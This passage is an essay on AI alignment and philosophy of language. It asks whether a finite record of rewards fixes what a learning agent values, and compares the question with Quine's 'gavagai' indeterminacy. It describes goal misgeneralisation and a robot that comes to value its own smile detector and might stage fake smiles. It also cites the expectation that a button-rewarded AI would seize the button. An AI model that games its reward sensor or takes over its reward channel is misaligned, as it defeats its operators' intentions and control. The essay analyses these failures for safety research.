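# Can rewards settle what a learner comes to value? Reward learning and the indeterminacy of reference

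## How a fixed reward gives value to a learned concept

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, as when an animal learns to press a lever for food. In artificial intelligence, it is a family of training methods in which a programmer writes a rule that outputs a higher number when things go better, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that the number tends to go up. Simple learners repeat whatever was rewarded before. More capable ones build a model of the world, use it to plan, and come to treat some of the things in it as worth bringing about. A designer controls the rewards but can't directly choose the values, so AI safety researchers want to know how far the rewards determine the values.

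Someone learning a word faces a similar problem, because they hear it on a limited number of occasions and have to work out what it applies to. In the twentieth century, W. V. Quine, Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke each argued, about words, predictions or rules, that a finite number of cases leaves far more open than common sense supposes. The most radical conclusion is indeterminacy of reference, the claim that no fact makes a word refer to one thing rather than another. Rewards raise the same worry, because each one arrives at a moment that fits many descriptions. But what a learner will come to value, given its rewards, depends on how its learning works. Whether any fact settles which concept it values is a separate question.

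### A hard-wired part and a learned part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has a model of the brain that makes the problem concrete. He divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, over 90 percent of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. On his account, it starts life producing noise and becomes useful only through learning. The smaller part is essentially the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which evolution wired with species-specific reflexes and drives.

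The hard-wired part contains the *reward function*, a fixed rule that outputs a number for how good the present moment is. Pain lowers the number, and eating when hungry raises it. In animals this rule evolved, and in a machine the designers would write it. The learned part contains a *world-model*, a picture of the world that the learner builds by predicting its sensory input and correcting its mistakes. The world-model develops variables for patterns in the input, then for patterns among those patterns, without anyone labeling them. Eventually one variable becomes active whenever the learner sees or thinks of a football, and another does the same for debt. Such a variable is a *concept*, and the set of things it applies to is its *extension*.

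A third component, the *value function*, connects the two. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) describes it as a learned predictor that takes the pattern of concepts a thought activates and predicts the reward the thought will lead to. A thought with a high score persists, leads to follow-up thoughts and can start to move the muscles, while a thought with a low score is replaced by another. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds of similar predictors for responses such as salivation, tears and goosebumps.

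Why should a brain need such a go-between? A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape spreads across the upper part of its view, which usually means a bird coming down. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have attached this reflex to the visual cortex. The cortex learns its patterns afresh in every mouse, and nothing in the genome specifies which neurons will end up representing birds. So the reflex has its own cruder visual system in the brainstem. The same limit applies to rewards. A hard-wired circuit can respond to a shape, a taste or an injury, but it has no direct line to "debt" or "colleague", and learning has to make that connection. (Some rewards, curiosity among them, depend on what the learner is thinking as well as on what happens outside it.)

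The model is a hypothesis. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls it "far from validated in its details" and lists some findings in its favour. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found disproportionately many distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its special-purpose machinery there. Fruit flies have around 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. These findings fit an elaborate hard-wired teacher, but neither tests how value attaches to a concept. Researchers also disagree about the model's starting point, that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes says that the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly would accept this idea and that most evolutionary psychologists,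 including Steven Pinker, would reject it.

Byrnes cares about the brain mainly because he expects AI researchers to arrive at the same broad design. Their source code would then have what he calls a slot for the reward function, which they could fill with anything they liked. He may be wrong about this, and many researchers think that large language models, which have a different design, can reach general intelligence without it. But even if he is wrong about the brain, the puzzle about rewards arises for any learner that has a fixed reward, concepts it formed itself, and a learned function from those concepts to value.

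### The slice of cake

Byrnes illustrates this with a slice of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cream cake, which he supposes he ate two years ago and has wanted again ever since. As the first forkful approaches his mouth, his world-model already represents that he is about to eat this cake, and his predictors forecast something mildly pleasant. He might have told a friend that the cake would be superb, and believed it, but the predictors learn from what the hard-wired part does and hardly at all from opinions.

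Then he tastes it. One copy of the signal from his tongue goes to the cortex, where it feeds the world-model, and another goes to the brainstem. There, fixed circuits respond to the taste and to his hunger by releasing hormones, starting salivation, changing his heart rate and issuing a large reward. The reward is higher than forecast, and this error changes the predictors so that the same thought will produce a higher forecast next time. Byrnes calls this update *credit assignment*, and it determines which concepts the value function will treat as good. He started with a fixed response to certain tastes, and now value is also attached to the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta", which can be active even when there is no cake nearby.

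This lets the concept steer plans. An idle thought about the cake activates the concept and gets a slightly good score. Wondering how to get some scores better, a workable plan better still, and a decision to ring the bakery best of all, because the predictors have learned over a lifetime that later thoughts in this sequence tend to be followed sooner by the real thing. Each thought displaces the one before it, and eventually the person orders the cake. Byrnes admits that this part of the account is loose. A vivid daydream about cake probably activates the concept more strongly than a trip to the cash machine does, yet it's the trip that leads to cake, so the strength of the activation can't be the full explanation. He now leaves open what in the brain distinguishes a serious plan from a fantasy, and assumes only that some signal does and that the predictors can learn to use it.

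The learner chooses a plan based on the value function's forecast, because the reward function responds only after something has happened (or, in some cases, after the learner has had a certain thought). In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Taking the drug would produce a high reward, but they refuse it because the thought of taking it has a low value. He presents this as a human instance of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learner trained with a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Refusing the drug is good sense, but it counts as a failure from the position of whoever wrote the reward function, because the learner is not pursuing the goal they intended.

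### Which concept gets the credit

So what a learner comes to value depends largely on where the credit for a reward goes. Byrnes says that, as a first approximation, it goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. He sees this as the default behavior of a predictor whose inputs describe the current thought and whose errors adjust the connections from those inputs.

A toy version makes the rule exact, although real predictors are surely more complicated. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if concept *i* is active and 0 if it isn't, and let the value function add up a weight *w*ᵢ for every active concept:

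*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

When a reward *r* arrives, each weight changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ = η(*r* − *V*)*c*ᵢ

where η is a small learning rate. Inactive concepts have *c*ᵢ = 0, so their weights stay put. Suppose that five concepts are active at the first bite (this cake, cake in general, marzipan, the fork, the friend's kitchen), that all weights start at zero, that the reward is 1 and that η is 0.1. Each weight rises to 0.1. If the same scene happens again, the forecast is 0.5, the error is 0.5, and each weight rises to 0.15. The weights end up approaching 0.2 apiece, the forecast approaches 1, and learning fades out. The predictions are by then excellent, and the fork has exactly as much value as the cake. Only a different occasion, such as a fork with no cake on it, would pull them apart.

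The toy model also reproduces one of Byrnes's qualifications to the rule. Once the existing concepts predict the reward, no error is left to learn from, so a better concept that forms later gets no credit in the same scenes. Psychologists call the corresponding effect in animals blocking.

His other qualifications concern timing and which signals each predictor receives. Someone who is punched in the back while thinking about a television programme doesn't usually come to dread the programme, because the brain seems to switch its attention to the punch before it learns what to associate with the pain. Nausea becomes associated with tastes from a few hours earlier, which fits the hours the body takes to react to poison. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock, or to feel sick at a taste that precedes nausea, but they don't learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a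 sound. Byrnes suspects that the predictor for nausea receives signals about taste and few or none about sound. If so, evolution has already limited what nausea can be associated with.

Credit can also go to the wrong concept because the learner misidentifies what it sees. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of Tessa punching somebody who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. The victim will flinch at Jessa from then on. The reward signal and the update calculation were both correct, but the update applied to "Jessa" because that was the active concept.

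Credit can only go to concepts that the learner has, so a learner can want only what it has a concept of. A person may find a new pattern of sounds delightful on first hearing it, but before that they neither liked nor disliked it and could not have planned to hear it. Similarly, Byrnes suggests, people did not already like their partner a year before learning that he existed. A machine's world-model may contain no concept that matches the reward function. This is certain early in training, when the world-model has no concepts of anything.

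### Which action, and which description

In most textbooks, the credit-assignment problem is a different one, that of working out which earlier choices led to a later outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which you go to lion country and lions maul you, so the part of your brain that came up with the trip ought to lose some influence. But before the mauling you also booked a flight, hired a car, got out of the car and took the path on the left, so it is hard to tell which choice to blame. Reinforcement learning has good methods for this. One of the best known, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the forecast of reward at each moment towards the forecast at the next. Over many trips, the lower forecast spreads back to the choices that reliably precede a mauling.

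Suppose the methods have correctly identified getting out of the car as the mistake. We still don't know what was bad about the moment when the pain came. You met lions, but you also met large animals, stood in long grass, and were far from help. All of these descriptions are true of the same moment. A person who learns to fear lions will behave much like one who learns to fear long grass when they are on that path, but differently at a zoo. The textbook problem is to work out which earlier action led to the outcome. The problem about reference is to work out the description under which the outcome counted as good or bad, and it would remain even if every reward came instantly.

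### The robot and Alice

Suppose a robot does chores for its operator, Alice. It has a camera and a *detector*, a hard-coded program that searches each camera image for the shape of a smile. The robot's entire reward is 1 when the detector finds a smile and 0 otherwise. The detector uses only the pixels and nothing from the world-model, so it has the same role as the taste circuits in the cake example. The robot has also learned concepts of Alice, people, faces and coffee, and perhaps, if it has learned about its own construction, of its camera and detector.

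One morning the robot brings Alice a coffee. Alice is pleased, she smiles, the camera forms an image, the detector fires, and the robot's memory stores a reward. This sequence is the *causal chain*. It takes well under a second, so the textbook problem of assigning credit across a long delay hardly arises here. The value function had not predicted this reward, so there is a prediction error to correct, and the credit goes to whichever concepts were active at the time.

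The candidate concepts could differ in breadth. The robot may have seen the event as something good happening to Alice, to a person or, more broadly still, to a person or animal. They could also differ in their place in the causal chain. The good thing may have been Alice's pleasure, her smile, the picture of the smile, the firing of the detector or the reward itself. These two differences can combine, so even a few options for each produce quite a few candidates.

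| Link in the causal chain | Narrow: Alice | Broad: people in general |
|---|---|---|
| The pleasure | Alice is pleased | Someone is pleased |
| The smile | Alice smiles | Someone smiles |
| The image | The camera forms an image of Alice smiling | The camera forms an image of anyone smiling |
| The detector | Alice's face sets off the detector | The detector fires |
| The reward | Alice's smile brings a reward | A reward arrives |

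In the right-hand column, "someone is pleased" applies only where there is a person to be pleased, while "the detector fires", further down, also applies to a toothpaste advertisement. The designers presumably wanted something from the top row, but what they built responds to the fourth, and the difference can matter a lot. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers an AI whose operator rewards it by pressing a button. The AI comes to want the button pressed. It works hard for the operator as long as that gets the button pressed, but Byrnes expects it to seize the button if it ever can.

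Suppose that the robot brings Alice coffee every morning for three years, and that Alice smiles when, and only when, she is pleased. The robot then has a *reward record*, a finite list of the situations it has met and the reward it received in each. The concepts in the table all fit this record equally well, which makes them *rival concepts*. If the designers added to the record by inviting Alice's brother to breakfast, or by holding a photograph of her in front of the camera, some rivals would predict the wrong reward and be ruled out. Could any finite reward record single out one concept, however cleverly the designers chose the situations?

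## What a finite record of rewards can and cannot determine

The worry that rewards don't determine which concept a learner values can mean three things. First, the reward record may fit many value functions. Second, the learner still ends up with one of these functions, so which one it has must also depend on things other than the rewards, namely its architecture, its starting point and the order of its experiences. Third, even if we knew exactly which value function the learner had, there might be no fact about which concept that function was about.

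A reward record that fits many value functions *underdetermines* which one the learner has. One of them may still be the right answer, and inspecting the learner's internals could show which. With *indeterminacy*, there is no fact about what the function is about, so inspecting the internals won't help.

### Four features and a weighted sum

In this example, Alice's robot has just four yes/no features: Alice is present (P), a human is present (H), someone is really smiling (S), and the detector is firing (D). Its value function is a weighted sum of these features, as in the cake example, and the reward equals D.

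When Alice smiles at breakfast, all four features are on and the reward is 1. When the kitchen is empty, all four are off, the forecast is 0 whatever the weights are, and the robot learns nothing. So three years of breakfasts come down to one equation:

*w*ₚ + *w*ₕ + *w*ₛ + *w*ᴅ = 1

It has infinitely many solutions. The robot could put all the weight on Alice, all of it on the detector, or 3 on Alice and −2 on humans in general, and its forecasts would be perfect every morning. But weights that start at zero stay equal, as they did with the cake, and here they stop at 0.25 each.

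Now Alice's brother Bob comes to stay. His smile brings a reward when Alice is absent, so her presence must have a weight of 0. His frown brings no reward although a human is present, so the presence of a human must also have a weight of 0. In the table, the robot goes back over its whole record after each new case until no errors remain.

| New case | P | H | S | D | Reward | Weights that fit every case so far | Where the robot settles (P, H, S, D) |
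|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice smiles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any four that add up to 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Bob smiles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | P is 0; H, S and D add up to 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Bob frowns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | P and H are 0; S and D add up to 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| A drawn curve sets off the detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | D is 1; the rest are 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

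The smile (S) and the detector's response (D) still occur together with Bob, so his case can't separate them. A curve drawn on a cardboard box separates them by activating only D. The forecast for the box is 0.5 and the reward is 1, so only D's weight rises. At the next real smile the forecast is too high, and both weights fall. After a few rounds of this, D's weight is 1 and S's is 0.

The designers might hope for a case that favours the smile, such as Alice smiling with her head turned so that the camera misses it. But then no reward arrives, and the error lowers the weight on S. Every case that separates the two has this effect. The reward is a copy of D, so a weight of 1 on D and 0 on everything else forecasts every possible situation correctly, and no case can ever count against it. (A robot with no concept of its detector couldn't settle there, which is one reason why real learners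 may not drift towards the sensor so neatly.)

### What chooses among the functions that fit

The robot splits weight evenly between features that always occur together because its weights start at zero. Its update rule is a simple form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) proves that when a weighted sum has more weights than independent cases, gradient descent that starts at zero with a small enough learning rate reaches the solution whose squared weights have the smallest total. Four weights of 0.25 have squares that total 0.25, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1.

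The final weights also depend on the starting weights. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) examines this dependence in detail. Suppose the designers give the robot a weight of 0.4 on Alice before its first breakfast. Her smile then leaves an error of 0.6, which is divided equally among the four features, so the weights end up at 0.55 for Alice and 0.15 for each of the others. This robot predicts a smiling Alice as well as the one that started at zero. But it gives a score of 0.7 to a plan that leaves Alice frowning, while the other robot gives that plan 0.5.

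Architecture can also exclude a feature entirely. If the value function receives no signal about the detector, D can't get any weight, and the other three features each settle at a weight of one third.

The order of events matters if the robot learns from each event once, as it happens. If it first learns from Bob's smiles, H, S and D rise to a third each. When Alice then smiles, the forecast is already right, so her presence, P, gains no value, much as in the blocking effect in animals. If the robot learns from Alice first, P rises to 0.25 and stays there while the robot learns from Bob, because P is off whenever he is alone with the robot. The robot meets the same two situations in both histories but values Alice's presence only in the second. This difference disappears if it later goes over the whole record until the errors vanish.

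### Counting the rivals

A weighted sum is a very restrictive form. Suppose instead that the value function can be any rule that sorts situations into good and bad. Four features make 16 combinations, and a rule can classify each as good or bad, which gives 2¹⁶ or 65,536 rules. (Some combinations can't occur, such as Alice without a human, but including them keeps the count simple.) The four cases in the table, which were enough to fix the weights completely, fix only four of a rule's 16 answers, so 2¹² or 4,096 rules still fit. Under one of these rules, a situation is good when the detector fires, unless a human is present and not smiling.

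In general, *k* features make 2^*k* situations and 2^(2^*k*) rules. After *m* distinct cases, 2^(2^*k* − *m*) rules still fit the record. Each new case halves the number, but repeats don't change it, so three years of Alice smiling count as one case. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 situations. A robot that had seen 10,000 of them would still have 2^1,038,576 rules that fit. For any situation it had not seen, exactly half of those rules would classify it as good.

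A learner that picked at random among the rules that fit its training cases would be guessing about every new case. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) compares such a learner with neural networks. Each learner received the right answers for 64 of the 128 situations that seven features make, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit those answers. The random learner did no better than chance on the other 64 situations. Ten-layer networks did far better, provided that the rule they had to learn was simple. Each network, trained from 1,000 random starts, arrived at many different rules, all of which fit the training cases.

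The networks did better because they favored simple rules. The number of rules grows exponentially with their complexity, so a rule picked at random is nearly always complicated. But the chance that a network with random weights expresses a particular rule falls exponentially with that rule's complexity. In one type of network the two effects roughly cancelled, so the network had a reasonable chance of expressing a simple rule even though complicated rules are far more numerous. When Mingard and colleagues drew the starting weights from a wider range, the networks learned different rules from the same data. The simplest rules were still around 10²⁵ times more likely than the average rule, but this no longer offset the number of complicated rules, and the networks did much worse on simple targets.

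A preference for simplicity helps only where the right answer is simple. The networks and the random learner do equally badly when their performance is averaged over every possible target, a result that learning theorists call "no free lunch". *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that a learning method can be justified only relative to some set of assumptions.

The simple goal can also be the one the designers didn't want. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that scores points by collecting apples and protects itself from monsters by collecting shields. Its training runs were short and full of monsters, so "collect apples and shields" worked about as well as "collect apples, and collect shields while monsters are around". In longer runs, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The post offers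 an untested guess that simpler goals win by default because they constrain fewer of the network's parameters, so more networks have them. A commenter suspects, also without an experiment, that the order in which things are learned matters more.

### How many examples are enough

A finite record can still guarantee something useful. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a bound in a few lines. It assumes that the learner has *N* candidate rules, that one of them is right, and that the examples come independently from one fixed source. A rule is bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of the situations from that source.

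A bad rule fits one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it fits *m* of them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most *N* bad rules. The chance that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most *N*e^(−ε*m*). To keep this below some small number δ, the learner needs

*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million candidate rules, an error of at most 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 1,700 examples. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a billion candidates require only about 2,400. But the set of candidates must still be limited. For a robot that considers every possible rule on 20 features, the formula gives about 73 million examples, though only about a million different situations exist.

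This guarantee answers the worry about rewards only for breakfasts. After enough mornings, the robot will very probably forecast the reward well on mornings of the same kind. But the bound measures error by how often a mistake comes up in the source. If smiles and detector firings always coincide at breakfast, a robot that values smiles and a robot that values the detector both have an error of 0. The guarantee holds for both and gives no reason to expect one over the other.

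Rare cases are nearly as much of a problem as absent ones. If a drawn smile appears at one breakfast in 10,000, there is an 84 percent chance that none of the 1,700 examples includes one. A rule that is wrong only about drawn smiles has an error of 0.01 percent, a hundredth of what the guarantee allows. A robot that makes plans can also create unusual situations itself, because it searches for whatever its value function scores highly, which could well be a drawn smile held up to its own camera.

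Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a version of this for agents that act. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is nearly as good a policy as "go to the cheese". Let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is somewhere else, and suppose that training accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If scores range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training will therefore accept this policy if α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows that training can accept such a policy, but not whether it would find one.

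Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the training mazes instead of drawing them from a fixed source. The adversary picks mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of what it could have scored, so if the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy that does nearly as well as possible against this adversary will also do well in any mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen. In their experiments, training methods of this kind misgeneralised less often than ordinary training on random mazes, but still did so sometimes.

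The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the situations where the goals conflict. Alice's robot doesn't meet this condition. An adversary would quickly teach it that Bob's smile counts as much as Alice's, but if the adversary chose cases where the detector was wrong about a smile, the reward would still favour the detector.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Alice might try to infer what the robot values from its behavior. The designers have a different problem, because they know the reward and want to predict what the robot will come to value. Researchers call Alice's problem *inverse reinforcement learning* and represent the agent's aims as a reward function. In the robot's case, that function would describe what it has come to value, which may differ from the rule its designers wrote.

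An observer who tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior also faces underdetermination. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much remains undetermined even if the observer knows how the agent chooses and knows its complete policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each state. In one standard model, the agent is noisily rational, so it takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions then produce the same policy if and only if one can be turned into the other through two kinds of change.

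One of these is *potential shaping*, which assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state *s* and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount that the agent applies to each further step into the future. Suppose a robot starts outside the kitchen, Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Entering the kitchen then adds 9 to the reward, each further step there subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. If the robot enters and leaves one step later, the deduction of 10 is discounted to 9, which cancels the 9 it gained by entering. If it stays for ever, the discounted deductions of 1 also add up to 9. Every route through the house therefore has the same total discounted reward as before, so the robot behaves exactly as it did, even though its new rewards appear to give the kitchen special importance.

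*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an observer can infer only the difference between two actions' long-run values from the ratio of their probabilities. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so these differences stay the same and observers can't detect the shaping. Econometricians faced the same problem when inferring people's preferences from their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result in part to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

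The other undetectable change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose coffee pleases Alice four times out of five. A robot that gets 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown expects 0.8 from making coffee. A robot that gets 0.5 for a smile and 2 for a frown also expects 0.8. If both expect 0.7 from making tea, both will make coffee, and nobody watching could tell which one would rather see Alice frown.

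Skalse and Abate prove that this difference doesn't matter for noisily rational agents as long as nothing changes, because any reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. If Alice comes to like coffee more and smiles nine times out of ten, the robot that prefers smiles expects 0.9 from coffee and keeps making it, while the robot that prefers frowns expects only 0.65 and switches to tea. Changing how a single state works, or changing the discount, is enough to remove the guarantee. The reward functions that fit the old behaviour can then be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

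These results assume an unusually well-informed observer. An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less than a noisy one, because its choices show which actions are best but not by how much. Observers also usually don't know how the agent chooses. A robot that makes Alice coffee may be trying to please her and succeeding, or trying to annoy her and failing. Skalse and Abate report impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann for an observer trying to learn both an agent's aims and its way of choosing. Degenerate solutions always exist, and preferring the simplest combined explanation doesn't remove them. The agent's world-model is also unknown, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty about it limits predictions of an AI's behaviour in a changed environment.

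### Missing evidence and missing facts

The problem so far has been a shortage of evidence, and the robot's designers can get much of the missing evidence by reading its weights. Many value functions fit the record, but that doesn't show that there is no fact about which one the robot has.

Noam Chomsky accused Quine of a similar mistake about translation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts. Chomsky pointed out that finite evidence underdetermines every theory, including our theories about tables and trees, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. He saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine replied that indeterminacy comes on top of underdetermination. Even if we settled on one complete theory of nature, and with it every physical fact, including the facts about trees, he held that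 rival translations of a language would remain. Since he also held that there are no facts beyond those that the physical facts fix, he concluded that nothing makes one translation the right one.

This sets a high bar for saying that there is no fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine applied the same standard to beliefs. There is no fact about what someone believes only if nothing in their nervous system, and so nothing in what they do or would do, could decide the matter; a lack of evidence isn't enough. By this standard, there are factual differences between most of the rivals in the four-feature example. A robot with 0.25 on each feature and a robot with 1 on the detector are in different physical states, and they would give different scores to a plan that ended with Bob frowning.

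But reading the weights may not settle what the robot values. Suppose the designers find a weight of 1 on D and 0 on everything else. "D" is their own label for a variable that becomes active when the detector fires, which is also when the camera image contains a certain pattern of pixels and when a reward is about to arrive. The weight shows how much the variable counts in the robot's plans, but not which of these things the variable stands for.

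## Quine's "gavagai": one occasion, many things referred to

Designers who find a weight on a variable still have to work out what the variable stands for. Quine raised the same problem about a word. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met. The language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, a speaker calls out "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Quine argues that she can confirm this guess as a translation of the whole remark and still be unable to tell what the word "gavagai" refers to. He then concludes that there is no fact about what it refers to.

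### What the linguist can find out

The linguist can't just wait for people to speak. Suppose the language has words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will probably say only one of them, and the linguist won't learn that the other two also apply. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. She also has to guess which response means yes. To help her guess, Quine suggests repeating people's own remarks back to them, since they will mostly agree with what they have just said.

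Her evidence is which situations prompt speakers to agree and which prompt them to disagree. Strictly, Quine says that the stimulation of the speaker's senses prompts the answer, because a good enough fake rabbit would get the same one. He also includes how speakers would answer in situations that never arise, so his argument, unlike the puzzle about the robot's breakfasts, doesn't depend on a shortage of cases.

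His next premise is that rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are present on exactly the same occasions. A *rabbit stage* is a brief slice of a rabbit's life, such as this rabbit during this second. An *undetached rabbit part* is a part that is still attached, such as the ear of a living rabbit. Quine adds the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, which philosophers call their fusion, and the property of rabbithood. If "gavagai" referred to any of these, speakers would agree to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its stages, one of its parts and a piece of the fusion.

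So the linguist's evidence can't settle which of these candidates "gavagai" refers to. To conclude that there is no fact to settle, Quine needs the further premise that any fact about what a word refers to would have to show up in how people are disposed to speak. Given that premise, if all their dispositions fit "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" equally well, there isn't even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". He applies this conclusion only to "gavagai" as a term for things. As a complete remark, "Gavagai" does have a correct translation, and the linguist can find it in the ordinary way.

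Many other guesses are wrong, and the linguist can find this out by asking about more cases. After one rabbit, "gavagai" might mean "food", but the linguist can ask "Gavagai?" over a bowl of beans and hear no. A yes to a brown rabbit rules out "white", and a no to a dog rules out "animal". In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use Quine's argument to ask whether people and AI systems mean the same things by their words. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of its training pictures. A picture of a wolf on grass can expose this mistake, just as the beans rule out "food", but no picture could show that a classifier applied "wolf" to undetached parts of wolves rather than to whole wolves.

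### "Is this the same gavagai?"

The linguist could try to narrow down the meaning by asking better questions. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, describes a rabbit behind a post, with its nose sticking out on one side and its tail on the other. The linguist could point to each in turn and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if gavagais are rabbits and no if they are rabbit parts, since a nose and a tail are different parts. Asking the same question about the rabbit in the hutch today and the one that was there yesterday should separate rabbits from rabbit stages. She could also ask how many gavagais there are.

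Quine replies that she can ask these questions only after translating "same" and "how many", and these translations are as uncertain as that of "gavagai". If she changes all the translations together, every answer stays the same.

| "Gavagai" refers to | The expression she took for "is the same as" means | "Two gavagais" means |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | is the same as | two rabbits |
| Undetached rabbit parts | belongs to the same animal as | parts of two different animals |
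| Rabbit stages | is a stage of the same animal as | stages of two different animals |

When she points to the nose and then the tail, speakers say yes, and this fits every row.

Quine argues that even someone who grew up speaking both languages could not settle which translation is right. He agrees that a bilingual person has some way of matching the two languages, somewhere in their nerves. But a second bilingual person could match them differently and still speak each language exactly as the first does. The two would disagree only when asked to translate.

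Quine never wrote out a complete rival translation. He thought it would take as much work as the original translation, and that anyone who considered what kind of evidence was possible would see that rivals must exist. Because Quine had left the rivals incomplete, Gareth Evans could challenge them in "Identity and Predication" (1975) by looking for sentences they would get wrong.

One of his cases, as Williams (2007) presents it in *Gavagai again*, combines two words. Suppose that "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts, and that speakers use "white gavagai" for white rabbits but not for a brown rabbit with a white foot. If their word for "white" applies to all white things, the brown rabbit's foot wrongly counts as a white gavagai, because it is both white and a rabbit part. If the word applies only to parts of white rabbits, "white gavagai" works but "white house" doesn't. If it applies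 to the parts of any white thing, "white house" works, but the toes on the brown rabbit's white foot wrongly count as white gavagais, because they are parts of a white foot.

Jerry Fodor added a similar case in 1993. An ear on a living rabbit is both an undetached rabbit part and an ear, or at least part of one. So it seems that, under the rival translation, speakers should agree that something is both a rabbit and an ear.

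A defender of Quine can change the grammar again. The word for "white" could work differently with each noun, so that "white gavagai" means a part of a white rabbit and "white house" means a part of a white house. This deals with the foot but makes the rules more complicated. Evans thought that Quine had overlooked simplicity as a constraint on theories of what words mean, but he conceded that he had tested only some plausible rivals and had not shown that every rival fails. David Lewis later tried to explain why some candidates are better than others by appealing to natural properties.

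Williams therefore constructs detailed rival interpretations for a large fragment of English, including its tenses. Evans had also thought tenses were a problem for stages, because a stage that exists only now can't have been running a minute ago. In Williams's version, "this rabbit was running" is true of a present stage if an earlier stage of the same rabbit was running. Similarly, a tiny part of a rabbit can count as white in one place and black in another if the same rabbit has a white part in the first place and a black part in the second. Each rival needs an extra basic relation, "stage of the same rabbit" or "part of the same rabbit", that the ordinary interpretation doesn't need. Williams says a full defence would have to extend these rules to all of natural language. It would also have to assume that rabbit stages and arbitrary rabbit parts exist, which some philosophers deny.

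### Swapping the objects

Quine had another argument, which doesn't depend on finding a clever grammar. It uses *proxy functions*, which he applied to ordinary objects in "Ontological Relativity" (1968). A proxy function gives every object a stand-in, and no two objects share one. Suppose the world contains only Alice, Bob and a cup. Alice is smiling and holding the cup, and Bob is doing neither. Bob stands in for Alice, the cup for Bob, and Alice for the cup. Each name now refers to the stand-in for whatever it referred to before, and each predicate applies to the stand-ins for the things it applied to before.

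| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Interpretation with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | Alice | Bob |
| "Bob" | Bob | the cup |
| "the cup" | the cup | Alice |
| "smiles" applies to | Alice | Bob |
| "holds" applies to | Alice and the cup, in that order | Bob and Alice, in that order |

"Alice smiles" is still true, because "Alice" now refers to Bob and "smiles" now applies to Bob. "Bob smiles" is still false, because "Bob" refers to the cup and "smiles" doesn't apply to the cup. "Alice holds the cup" is true, "something smiles" is true and "everything smiles" is false, all as before. If *f* is the proxy function and *F* is the set of things that a predicate applies to, then

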